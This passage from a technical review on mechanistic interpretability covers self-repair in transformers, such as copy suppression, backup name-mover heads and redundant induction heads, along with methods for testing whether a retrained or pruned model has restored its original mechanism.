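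The most helpful neurons had usually been lowering the right answer's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. Which neurons helped most varied from token to token. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They estimated that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so anti-erasure is only part of what happens in an MLP.

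Attention heads can also counteract earlier parts of the model by lowering the logit of a token those parts would copy from the context. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain the two negative name movers of the IOI circuit this way, concentrating on head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of what this head does on ordinary text.

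In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads suppress "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, the prediction is weaker and the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues divided up the repair by measuring how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed after the ablation. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. This share is neither relocation nor substitution, since the negative heads do not start copying "Mary" but only suppress it less. The calculation covers only attention heads, so the negative heads' share of all self-repair in the task could differ once MLPs and LayerNorm are included.

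Copy suppression can also produce a real takeover, in which a second head takes over the suppression. If head 7 in layer 10 is missing, the prediction it would have suppressed reaches the other negative head, in layer 11, at full strength, and that head often suppresses it instead. This relocation requires no special backup machinery, because the second head responds to a strong prediction as it always does.

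### Dormant backups

The backup name movers are the clearest example of a takeover. McDougall and colleagues found that they respond to the name movers in the opposite way to the negative heads:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Mary" when the name movers predict it | More | Less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Response when the name movers are missing | Suppress "Mary" less | Copy "Mary" more |

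Both responses help the model give the right answer, but only the backups do what the name movers did. Four of the backups behave much like ordinary name movers, so they are a case of relocation. The other four are harder to classify because they don't perform quite the same computation.

When Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with LayerNorm's divisors fixed at their values from the intact run, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling does not explain most of their response.

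It is less clear what keeps the backups inactive in the intact model. To test whether they respond to the residual stream already pointing towards "Mary", McDougall and colleagues removed only that direction from the name movers' output as the later heads received it. Most of the backups hardly changed, so they must depend on something else in the name movers' output that nobody has yet identified.

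### Why repair exists at all

Language models never lose heads in normal use, so spare heads seem to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero and so rewards a network for not relying on any one of them. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows the Hydra effect, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may strengthen it. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But the two families differ in other ways, such as whether they use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

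McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might produce a "natural dropout". If weight updates occasionally break a part, a network that tolerates the loss will do better during training, even if the tolerance is useless afterwards. They call this conjecture, and no one appears to have tested it.

Rushing and Nanda favour a third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose several heads can all copy a name when the stream carries a signal that one is needed. The first head to detect this signal copies the name and writes a second signal that keeps the others from copying it too. If that head is removed, the first signal is still in the stream, and a later head copies the name instead. Self-repair would then result from how the model normally divides its work.

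The backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, when nothing has been ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. Some heads also respond to their own output. When the experimenters added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into its own input, the head's direct effect shrank, and adding more of the output shrank it further.

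But other heads respond to their own output by increasing their direct effect, which we would not expect from a "job done" signal. Rushing and Nanda also report an anecdotal impression that previous-token and induction heads do not get repaired. They add that it is hard to split complex circuits, such as the one containing the S-inhibition heads, into interchangeable pieces spread over many layers. The hypothesis may hold for simple jobs, like copying a name, but not for many others.

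Rescaling and copy suppression can both be explained without assuming that they exist to repair damage. LayerNorm rescales its input whether or not that helps, and copy suppression is useful in an intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 7 in layer 10 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. If the head's function is to curb overconfident copying, its part in self-repair is a by-product. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but their LayerNorm result made them doubt it.

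### Redundancy in induction heads

A behaviour can also survive because several parts were already doing the same work before the ablation. For example, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on sequences of two labelled images followed by another image from one of the two classes, which the model had to label. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, from nearly 100% to 98%, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. The strongest head also reached 98% when the other seven were removed.

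These heads are all in the last layer, so they don't receive each other's outputs and can't respond when one is removed. The remaining heads kept working as before, which was enough. Singh and colleagues did not use dropout either. When they trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it still learned the task, but more slowly. Extra heads may therefore exist because they speed up training, a reason unrelated to repair.

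Redundant heads can produce the same ablation results as a dormant backup. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories and on recalling a code word from earlier in the text. In one training run, four heads in the first layer did most of the recalling. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, but ablating all four lowered it by 69, from 84% to 15%. The joint drop is 1.9 times the sum of the separate drops, the same ratio as in the IOI experiment. Yet heads in the same layer cannot respond to one another, so none of the four was a dormant backup for the others. The IOI ratio on its own is therefore weak evidence of takeover. The measured change in the backups' output is much better evidence, as is the damage from preventing that change.

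Two papers from 2026 report how much performance larger models lose when their induction heads are removed, and their results differ considerably. Xu tested the induction heads' pattern-completion rule on 2,000 sequences of mostly random tokens. The table shows the share of sequences for which the model's top prediction was right, before and after Xu zeroed heads that attend as an induction head should.

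| Model | Accuracy before | Heads ablated | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 4.7% | 2 | 0.05% |
| Pythia 410M | 3.7% | 3 | 0.85% |
| Pythia 410M | 3.7% | 8 | 0.10% |
| Pythia 410M | 3.7% | 11 | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 11 | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 2 | 0.05% |

In Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B, removing two heads destroys nearly all of the ability, and nothing appears to take over. In Pythia 410M, almost a quarter of the ability remains after three heads are removed, and it disappears only when eleven are removed.

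The starting accuracies are so low that these results should be interpreted cautiously. For OLMo 1B, 1.00% is 20 sequences and 0.05% is one. Counting only top predictions can also hide partial compensation. If the right token is barely in first place, a small drop in its logit can turn a success into a failure, even if later parts of the model have compensated for most of the damage. The random controls also varied widely. In Pythia 1B, Xu ablated nine random sets of heads, matched by layer to the 11-head set, and accuracy afterwards ranged from 0.65% to 36%, so at least one random ablation raised accuracy almost ninefold.

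Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a more sensitive measure on GPT-2 small. The model read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and Wang measured how much its loss fell on the copy. Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this benefit. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Wang chose the 30 from the weights alone, by looking for heads whose outputs align with the inputs of others in the group.

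More than a third of the copying benefit survived without the five main heads. Wang attributes this to redundancy among the other 25 heads, since ablating any one of them alone has little effect. The experiment does not show whether those heads were already contributing or became active only after the ablation. Some of them may also supply information to induction heads and so be unable to replace those heads.

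The two papers measure different things, so their results don't establish that GPT-2 small has spare induction heads and OLMo 1B has none. Xu also ablated six heads, only three of them confirmed induction heads, in a separately trained model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. That model's accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85%, but a loss-based test might have found considerable copying left in it too. The difference between Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M is more informative, because Xu used the same task and score for both.

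### Recovery from a damaged prompt

Self-repair after an ablation requires spare capacity in the network, whereas recovery from a damaged prompt requires redundancy in the remaining text. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 has an obvious continuation even if one of the numbers is wrong, so the original mechanism may still be able to work from the others.

Garg and Beck traced this kind of recovery, which they call context restoration, by activation patching. They ran a model on a corrupted prompt, replaced its internal state at chosen positions with the state from the clean prompt, and measured the change in the correct answer's logit. In the first layer of a ten-layer attention-only model they trained on number sequences, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one. A few layers later, patching an uncorrupted position had the larger effect,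 and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from patching the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift, at depths that varied with the task.

Garg and Beck interpret this as a two-phase process of repair. But any transformer has to carry information from earlier positions to the one where it makes its prediction, so patching would probably show much the same shift without a special repair process. Comparing internal states gives better evidence that the usual computation went ahead. In the ten-layer model, when the answer was right, the state at the final position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to its clean counterpart (1 means the same direction). When the answer was wrong, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. In the pretrained models, the state often stayed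 close to its clean counterpart whether the answer was right or wrong, so this comparison is less informative for them.

The head ablations cover only the small attention-only models. Garg and Beck made four, six or all eight heads in a layer attend equally to every token up to the current one. Accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over the choice of layer, stayed close to its earlier level. They take this to mean that recovery does not depend on any particular subset of heads within a layer. But the average could hide one layer that matters a great deal, and they ablated only one layer at a time. A similar test on GPT-2 small could make the name mover heads look unimportant, because backup heads in later layers would take over their function. The small models were also trained with dropout, which exposed them to missing activations, although their training included no corrupted sequences.

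The most practical result is a linear classifier that estimates the risk of a wrong answer from the pretrained model's state at the end of the corrupted prompt, after only the first layer. Its average AUC is 0.78, which means it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught between 16% and 33% of the failures. These figures pool light and heavy corruption, so the classifier may partly be detecting how badly the prompt is damaged. It also cannot distinguish between the ways later layers might reach a right answer, because it uses a state from before those layers run.

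## How could one tell whether the original mechanism has come back?

Researchers who keep a copy of the original model can compare it with the recovered model by running both on the same inputs and switching off any part of either. They first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. It could mean at least four things: the same parts, algorithm, representations or weights.

The parts are the same if the heads and neurons that mattered before the damage matter again. The algorithm is the same if the model goes through the same steps, such as finding the repeated name and discarding it, even if different parts carry them out. The representations are the same if the vectors passed between steps encode the same information in the same way. The weights are the same if training has returned them to their old values. Identical weights guarantee the other three, but they are a much stricter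 requirement than necessary, because reordering the neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes many weights without changing any outputs.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Even in an undamaged model, parts can change while the algorithm stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints to follow Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of ordinary training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped moving names at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model remained good at IOI.

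To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained model and measured how important each of its steps had been earlier in training. For the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, they compared the effect of cutting that connection with that of cutting off everything upstream of the name movers. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. None changed dramatically when individual heads switched roles. A ratio of 50% leaves half of the effect unexplained, so these results are good evidence that the outline of the algorithm was stable, but weaker evidence about its details.

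### One algorithm or two?

It is harder to say when two algorithms are the same. A much-studied case is modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 positions. The networks learned to place each number on a circle, and Zhong and colleagues found two ways of getting from there to the sum. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. If $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for $c$ are

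$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The Pizza score has an extra factor that approaches zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

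McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and combining the groups picks out the right one. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza would be different implementations of the same algorithm.

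In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a supposed Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed the same disc of midpoints, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. A network with another architecture produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead, so the method can detect a difference. They conclude that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in training.

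Zhong and colleagues measured a real difference between their networks. They used a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that the correct answer's score depends less on the distance between the inputs. Their example Pizza network measured 0.17 and their example Clock network 0.85. The dispute is over whether such differences amount to a different algorithm. If a damaged network recovered by switching from Pizza to Clock, or the reverse, Zhong and colleagues would have to say that its algorithm had changed, and McCracken and colleagues that it had not. As with the patients reaching for a glass, researchers need to choose the level of description before they look at the results.

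### From sameness to kinds of recovery

Once the level is fixed, parts and algorithm are enough to define restoration and both forms of compensation.

| | Original algorithm | Different algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Original parts** | Restoration | Substitution |
| **Different parts** | Relocation | Substitution |

A model's representations and weights are evidence about where it belongs in this table. A real model can also be a mixed case, in which some of the original heads function again and new heads do the rest.

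The table omits suppression because a suppressed mechanism is present but has no effect. The original parts still carry out the original algorithm, but something later in the model cancels the result or doesn't use it. If the damage only suppressed the mechanism, a little retraining might remove the suppression, which would be restoration. But retraining could also build a new mechanism and leave the old one suppressed.

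### A worked example

Suppose one part of a model originally supplied a logit difference of 3. Bad training then ruined the behaviour, and retraining brought the logit difference back to 3. The table shows three ways this could have happened. The numbers are invented and assume that contributions add together and that ablating a part removes exactly what it contributes.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
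|---|---|---|---|
| Old part contributes | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Other part contributes | 0, or 2.5 if the old part fails | 3 | 5 |
| **Logit difference** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| After ablating the old part | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| After ablating the other part | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| After ablating both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recovery fraction is 1 in every case, but a second ablation distinguishes the models. It switches off the old part after the recovery, as an earlier ablation did in the original model to show that the part mattered.

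In Model A the old part produces all of the behaviour again, but ablating it causes a drop of only 0.5. Using that drop to measure the part's importance would suggest that it supplies only a sixth of the behaviour. In Model B the old part contributes nothing. In Model C it still pushes towards the wrong answer but the new part outweighs it, so the model does better without the old part. Model C's recovery is also fragile, because pruning the new part would leave the model favouring the wrong answer.

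With noisy measurements, 2.5 and 3 might be hard to tell apart. Ablating the other part distinguishes the models much more clearly, since it leaves Model A at 3 and takes Model B to 0. But no ablation in the table shows whether Model B's new part runs the old algorithm or a different one. The next table lists tests that could, with the result we would expect from each kind of recovery.

| Test | Restoration | Relocation | Substitution by new parts |
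|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the old parts | As much harm as in the original model | Little harm | Little harm |
| Look for backups to the old parts | The same backups as before | None | None |
| Swap the old parts' outputs with the original model's | Little change | Large change | Large change |
| Compare the weight changes | Recovery reverses the damage | Recovery goes elsewhere | Recovery goes elsewhere |
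| Compare representations | Similar throughout | Similar once the step is complete | Different |
| Try unusual inputs | The old errors | The old errors | New errors |

### What a second ablation can miss

The main danger, as in Model A, is that a working part looks unimportant because something else can fill in for it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such cases as OR gates. A later part needs a signal from either of two earlier parts, so removing one has almost no effect, but removing both has a large effect. In an AND gate, the later part needs both signals, so removing either one breaks it.

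One remedy is to start from a corrupted run and repair one connection, rather than start from a normal run and corrupt one. Repairing either input to an OR gate restores the signal, so both inputs show up as important. Neither input to an AND gate shows up this way, because repairing one has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

OR gates also complicate the comparison with the original model. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output needs only one input to each OR gate, so most methods for finding circuits leave out some of the others. A researcher who maps a model before damaging it could therefore miss a spare path, find it after the recovery, and mistake it for a new one.

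### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation is a systematic way to look for backups. The researcher chooses a set of parts $S$, which in a recovered model would be the original circuit or one class of its heads. The method then measures how much every other part matters, once with $S$ working and once with $S$ ablated. If $z$ stands for the model's logits and the subscript lists what has been ablated, the two effects of ablating a part $u$ are

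$$\delta_u = z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}.$$

The score for $u$ is the growth in the size of its effect,

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is an average squared size that gives more weight to tokens the intact model considers likely. The invented models show how this works, with the logit difference in place of $\mathcal{E}$. In Model A, ablating the backup costs nothing while the old part is working and 2.5 once it is gone, so the score is 2.5. In Model B the other part is worth 3 either way, so its score is 0.

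Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each part in the intact model can fail to reveal a dormant backup. A model can contain a backup and a useless part that have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated alone. Any score calculated from those measurements is the same for both, but only the backup starts to matter when $S$ is removed. This is a worst case. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small contribute a little even in the intact model, so ordinary scores could detect them.

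However, they don't detect it very well. With the three name movers as $S$, conditional co-ablation separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. Gong and colleagues then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most closely matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and effect on the output. With these sets as $S$, the AUC for the same backups fell to 0.40, a little worse than guessing. The method's results therefore depend on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the ablation disturbs the model.

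The results are weaker in other respects. Average precision, which is higher when the true backups are nearer the top of the method's list, was 0.557 out of 1. Gong and colleagues also tried the method on four kinds of mechanism, comparing its ranking of heads with a separate measurement of how much repair each head carried out. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. A high score also does not show that a part does what $S$ used to do. I expect the method to be most useful for listing candidates, which the researcher then checks by holding each one at its normal output.

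### Swapping activations between models

The original and recovered models have the same layout, so an experimenter can copy a head's output from one model into the same head of the other while both read the same text. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced this method, called cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They studied Llama-7B and several fine-tuned versions of it on a task in which the model reads where objects are ("The apple is in Box F") and must name what one box contains. Fine-tuning on arithmetic had raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%.

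Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads in the original model. In Goat-7B, a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy on their own, while random circuits of the same size reached about 1%. When they copied the outputs of Goat-7B's answer-fetching heads into the original model, its accuracy rose to Goat-7B's level. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved the old mechanism rather than replacing it. Fine-tuning had also enlarged the mechanism, since Goat-7B's own circuit had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

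Nobody had damaged these models, but the same method can be used to study recovery if the experimenter patches in both directions. In the invented example, copying the original part's output of 3 into Model A changes nothing. Copying it into Model B gives 6, and copying it into Model C gives 8, because the new parts are still contributing. When the experimenter instead copies the old part's output from a recovered model into the original model, the output from Model B contributes nothing, and the output from Model C makes the original model score the wrong answer above the right one.

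A failed swap doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm has changed. Retraining might have changed only how the model encodes its signals, in which case the other model couldn't use the copied vectors. Prakash and colleagues found it interesting that their models were compatible, since fine-tuning could have changed the encoding completely. A successful swap can also mislead, particularly for late heads. A name mover writes "Mary" almost directly into the output, so a closely related model will probably read it correctly no matter how the head found the name. Swapping the heads that detect the repeated name would better test whether the whole algorithm has returned.

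### The direction of the weight changes

For damage caused by training, one can also ask whether the recovery retraced its steps. Let $\theta_0$, $\theta_d$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights of the original, damaged and recovered models, each written as one long vector. Exactly reversing the damage would mean moving by $\theta_0 - \theta_d$, while the actual recovery moved by $\theta_r - \theta_d$. The test is the cosine of the angle between them:

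$$\cos\phi = \frac{(\theta_r - \theta_d)\cdot(\theta_0 - \theta_d)}{\lVert\theta_r - \theta_d\rVert\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_d\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the recovery headed straight back towards the original weights, and 0 means that it went off at a right angle. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so even 0.1 would be far above chance. It would also be far from a return. If the two weight changes are equally long, then

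$$\lVert\theta_r - \theta_0\rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos\phi)\,\lVert\theta_d - \theta_0\rVert^2,$$

and with a cosine of 0.5 the recovered model is still exactly as far from the original as the damaged model was.

A low cosine does not rule out restoration, because very different weights can compute the same thing. Bad training and retraining may also move some weights in the same direction, for example if both use sentences of the same form and so teach the model that form. This can hide a real reversal in other weights. Calculating the cosine separately for the heads of the original circuit helps, since the figure for the whole model may mostly reflect weights unrelated to the behaviour. A high cosine for those heads is good evidence of restoration, though it still needs support from an ablation. The test does not apply to parts that pruning has permanently removed.

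### Comparing representations

Weights can differ while the vectors they produce stay much the same, so another approach is to compare the vectors. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) do this to test whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's vectors are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. If neither the variants nor the other model is reliably closer, the two models probably share an algorithm. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

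Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they had built by hand to detect whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. All the models were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits on IOI, and congruity on that task averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M.

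Measuring congruity on a recovered model would take more care, because the model inherits most of its weights from the original. Its representations could be similar almost everywhere even if the one mechanism of interest is gone. In one experiment, Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned the half of GPT-2 small's attention heads with the smallest weights. The pruned model scored 0.92 against the original on CKA, a similarity measure where 1 means that two sets of representations match, even though the pruning had removed the IOI circuit's output heads. A comparison limited to IOI sentences, and to the positions and layers where the circuit works, would have a better chance of detecting the loss.

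### Inputs outside the retraining data

A substituted algorithm should make different mistakes from the original. The researcher therefore needs inputs on which the original algorithm fails in a known way, and these should not appear in the retraining data. For IOI, the sentences that repeat both names would work. A restored model should fail on them about as often as GPT-2 small did, and so should a model that has moved the same algorithm to other heads.

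Unusual inputs sometimes reveal the difference between two algorithms only when the experimenter also ablates part of the network. In modular addition, the Pizza algorithm is known to do poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. But Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that was opposite on one circle was usually not opposite on another, and the weakness did not show in the complete network. When they left the network only one circle, overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero at particular distances between the inputs. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance even with one circle.

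The test can also miss a circuit that has come back, because retraining may alter the model's error rate by changing how it handles long or odd sentences in general. A more convincing test is to predict which inputs each candidate algorithm should get wrong, then check which prediction matches the model's errors.

### Checks that can pass a broken model

Some easier checks are unreliable, such as confirming that the original parts are still there. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's model with 30% of its MLP neurons removed would have passed, since it kept all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but its accuracy was only 17.7%. The name movers' total contribution to the logit difference had fallen from 3.58 to −1.10, so together they now promoted the wrong name, much like the old part in Model C.

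Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem either. On children's stories, the model with the inverted name movers had a perplexity of 74.6, while another model, from which Faumi and Sumanathilaka had removed 30% of the heads at random, scored worse at 140.1. But the model with the inverted name movers did worse on IOI, with an average logit difference of −2.48 compared with −0.71 for the other model.

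Accuracy on IOI itself exposed the failure, since the model did much worse than guessing between two names. An audit that relied on perplexity and a list of surviving heads would have missed it. The cause is less certain, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that the pruning removed the largest neurons, which supplied the heads with information, but their stated method removed the neurons with the smallest weights.

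A more sophisticated check is to measure the original circuit's faithfulness to the recovered model, which is how closely the circuit's output matches the whole model's when everything outside the circuit is set to replacement values. A high score would suggest that the original mechanism is back.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, give reasons to be careful with such scores. They took pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic methods had found for four language-model tasks, and checked which one better reproduced the full model's behaviour on new prompts. With resample ablation, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score 13.2% to 24.4% of the time, depending on the method. Pooled across the methods, the rate was 18.0% with resample ablation, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation.

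Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement values, which change the inputs to the remaining parts of the circuit. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the replaced signals to their normal values. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and the reversal held on prompts they had not used in the search. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that distorted inputs can cause these errors but not that they are always the main cause. With resample ablation, the wrongly favoured circuits were only about one or two percentage points worse on average. A circuit that reproduces behaviour better is also not necessarily closer to the real mechanism. If the old circuit is slightly less faithful to the recovered model than it was to the original, that is weak evidence that the mechanism has changed.

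### Controls

These tests mean little without a comparison, and the most important control is an undamaged copy of the model that receives the same retraining. Heads change roles even in ordinary training, so some of the differences between the original and recovered models may not come from the damage. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a related control in a study of models that were fine-tuned on a narrow subject and then behaved badly well outside it. Three of its models learned from harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, respectively. A fourth learned from benign medical advice, which helps to show which changes come from medical fine-tuning itself.

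Another control is random damage of equal size. For bad training, this means moving the weights the same distance in a random direction, and for pruning, it means deleting the same number of heads at random from the same layers. If the model recovers from random damage in the same way, the recovery is probably weak evidence about the particular mechanism. The random damage also needs to harm the behaviour as much as the original damage did, as it did with Gong and colleagues' random sets of heads, because deleting three unimportant heads leaves almost nothing to recover from.

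Another possibility is that the recovered model has the same algorithm only because training tends to find it. Tigges and colleagues found broadly similar IOI algorithms in separately trained Pythia models of very different sizes, so a damaged model might relearn the old algorithm even if nothing of it had survived. Training a new network from scratch on the same data can test this. If the new network ends up with the same algorithm, finding that algorithm in the recovered model is not evidence that the original survived. If the recovered model learned it much faster, something useful probably did survive, though perhaps only a general knowledge of language. Retraining sets are often too small for a new network to learn language from. In that case, a fairer comparison would be to reset only the damaged heads to random values and retrain from there.

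Finally, researchers should repeat each ablation with several replacement values. A retrained model may react differently from the original to the unfamiliar states that an ablation can create. The old part could then seem to have gained or lost importance when all that has changed is the model's tolerance of strange inputs. Li and Janson's optimal ablation reduces this problem by using the constant

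$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x), M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output when the constant $a$ replaces the part's output, and $L$ measures the difference between the two. On average, no other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, which can be no better than the best one. Resample ablation draws its values at random, so its expected harm is an average over many constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Any extra harm from those methods is spoofing.

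The best constant has to be found separately for the original and the recovered model, because later parts may have adapted to different inputs. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the part's average output. Even the best constant may slightly distort what later parts compute, so it makes sense to report optimal ablation alongside the usual methods. If the old part's importance returns to its original level under all of them, the choice of replacement value is unlikely to explain the result. If it returns only under zero ablation, the retrained model may just be more sensitive to zeros.

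## Where does a function return when a model is retrained after losing parts?

Where the function returns depends largely on what retraining can change. A deleted layer cannot come back, but weights that were only set to zero may grow back if training can update them, which could amount to restoration. Researchers sometimes also freeze surviving parts so that training cannot alter them, which further limits where the function can return.

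Zeroed weights do not always grow back, even when nothing holds them at zero. Suppose a neuron reads an input $x$ through incoming weights $w$ and adds $v\,f(w \cdot x)$ to the residual stream, where $f$ is its activation function and $v$ is its outgoing weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that contribution, training adjusts the weights according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = f(w\cdot x)\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (g\cdot v)\,f'(w\cdot x)\,x.$$

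Whether retraining can restore a pruned neuron can depend on which of its parameters the pruning code sets to zero. In GPT-2 small, the activation function $f$ satisfies $f(0)=0$. If pruning zeroes a neuron's input weights $w$, output weights $v$ and bias, then the gradients for $w$ and $v$ are also zero, and the neuron stays dead however long training lasts. If pruning zeroes only $w$ or only $v$, the neuron can usually recover.

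### Recovery with most of the model frozen

Jha (2026), *Half the Experts, All the Code*, deleted three quarters of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, leaving 64 of 256 in each layer. The share of programming problems it solved fell from 89.0% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 77.2% to 65.9% on another. Jha then froze the surviving experts, which made up most of the pruned model, and trained the rest on the original model's answers to about 1,900 prompts. Only the routers, the attention layers and a shared expert that processes every token could change. The scores rose to 84.1% and 68.5%, which are recovery fractions of 0.52 and 0.23. Across both benchmarks, the model solved 43 problems that it had failed before retraining and failed 24 that it had solved.

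Each surviving expert still gave the same output for a given input, so the recovery came from sending tokens to different experts, changing what those experts received, and changing what the shared parts added. Jha did not test whether the recovered model reproduces the deleted experts' computation.

It is also unclear whether the lost ability had a definite location. Jha ran the original model on its own solutions and measured how much of its routing weight went to the experts that pruning later deleted. On average, those experts received around half of the weight. Their share was only 1.0 percentage point higher on problems that the pruned model failed than on problems it solved, a difference that could be due to chance. Jha concludes that pruning caused a diffuse loss of capacity rather than removing experts that particular problems needed.

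Retraining can also fail because too little of the model can change. Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. They added a module loosely modelled on the cerebellum and trained the networks on two tasks using strings of zeros and ones. One task was to report whether the last digit matched an earlier one, and the other was to report whether the latest stretch of digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Silencing the module lowered accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points on the matching task and 45 on the odd-or-even task, where accuracy fell close to chance.

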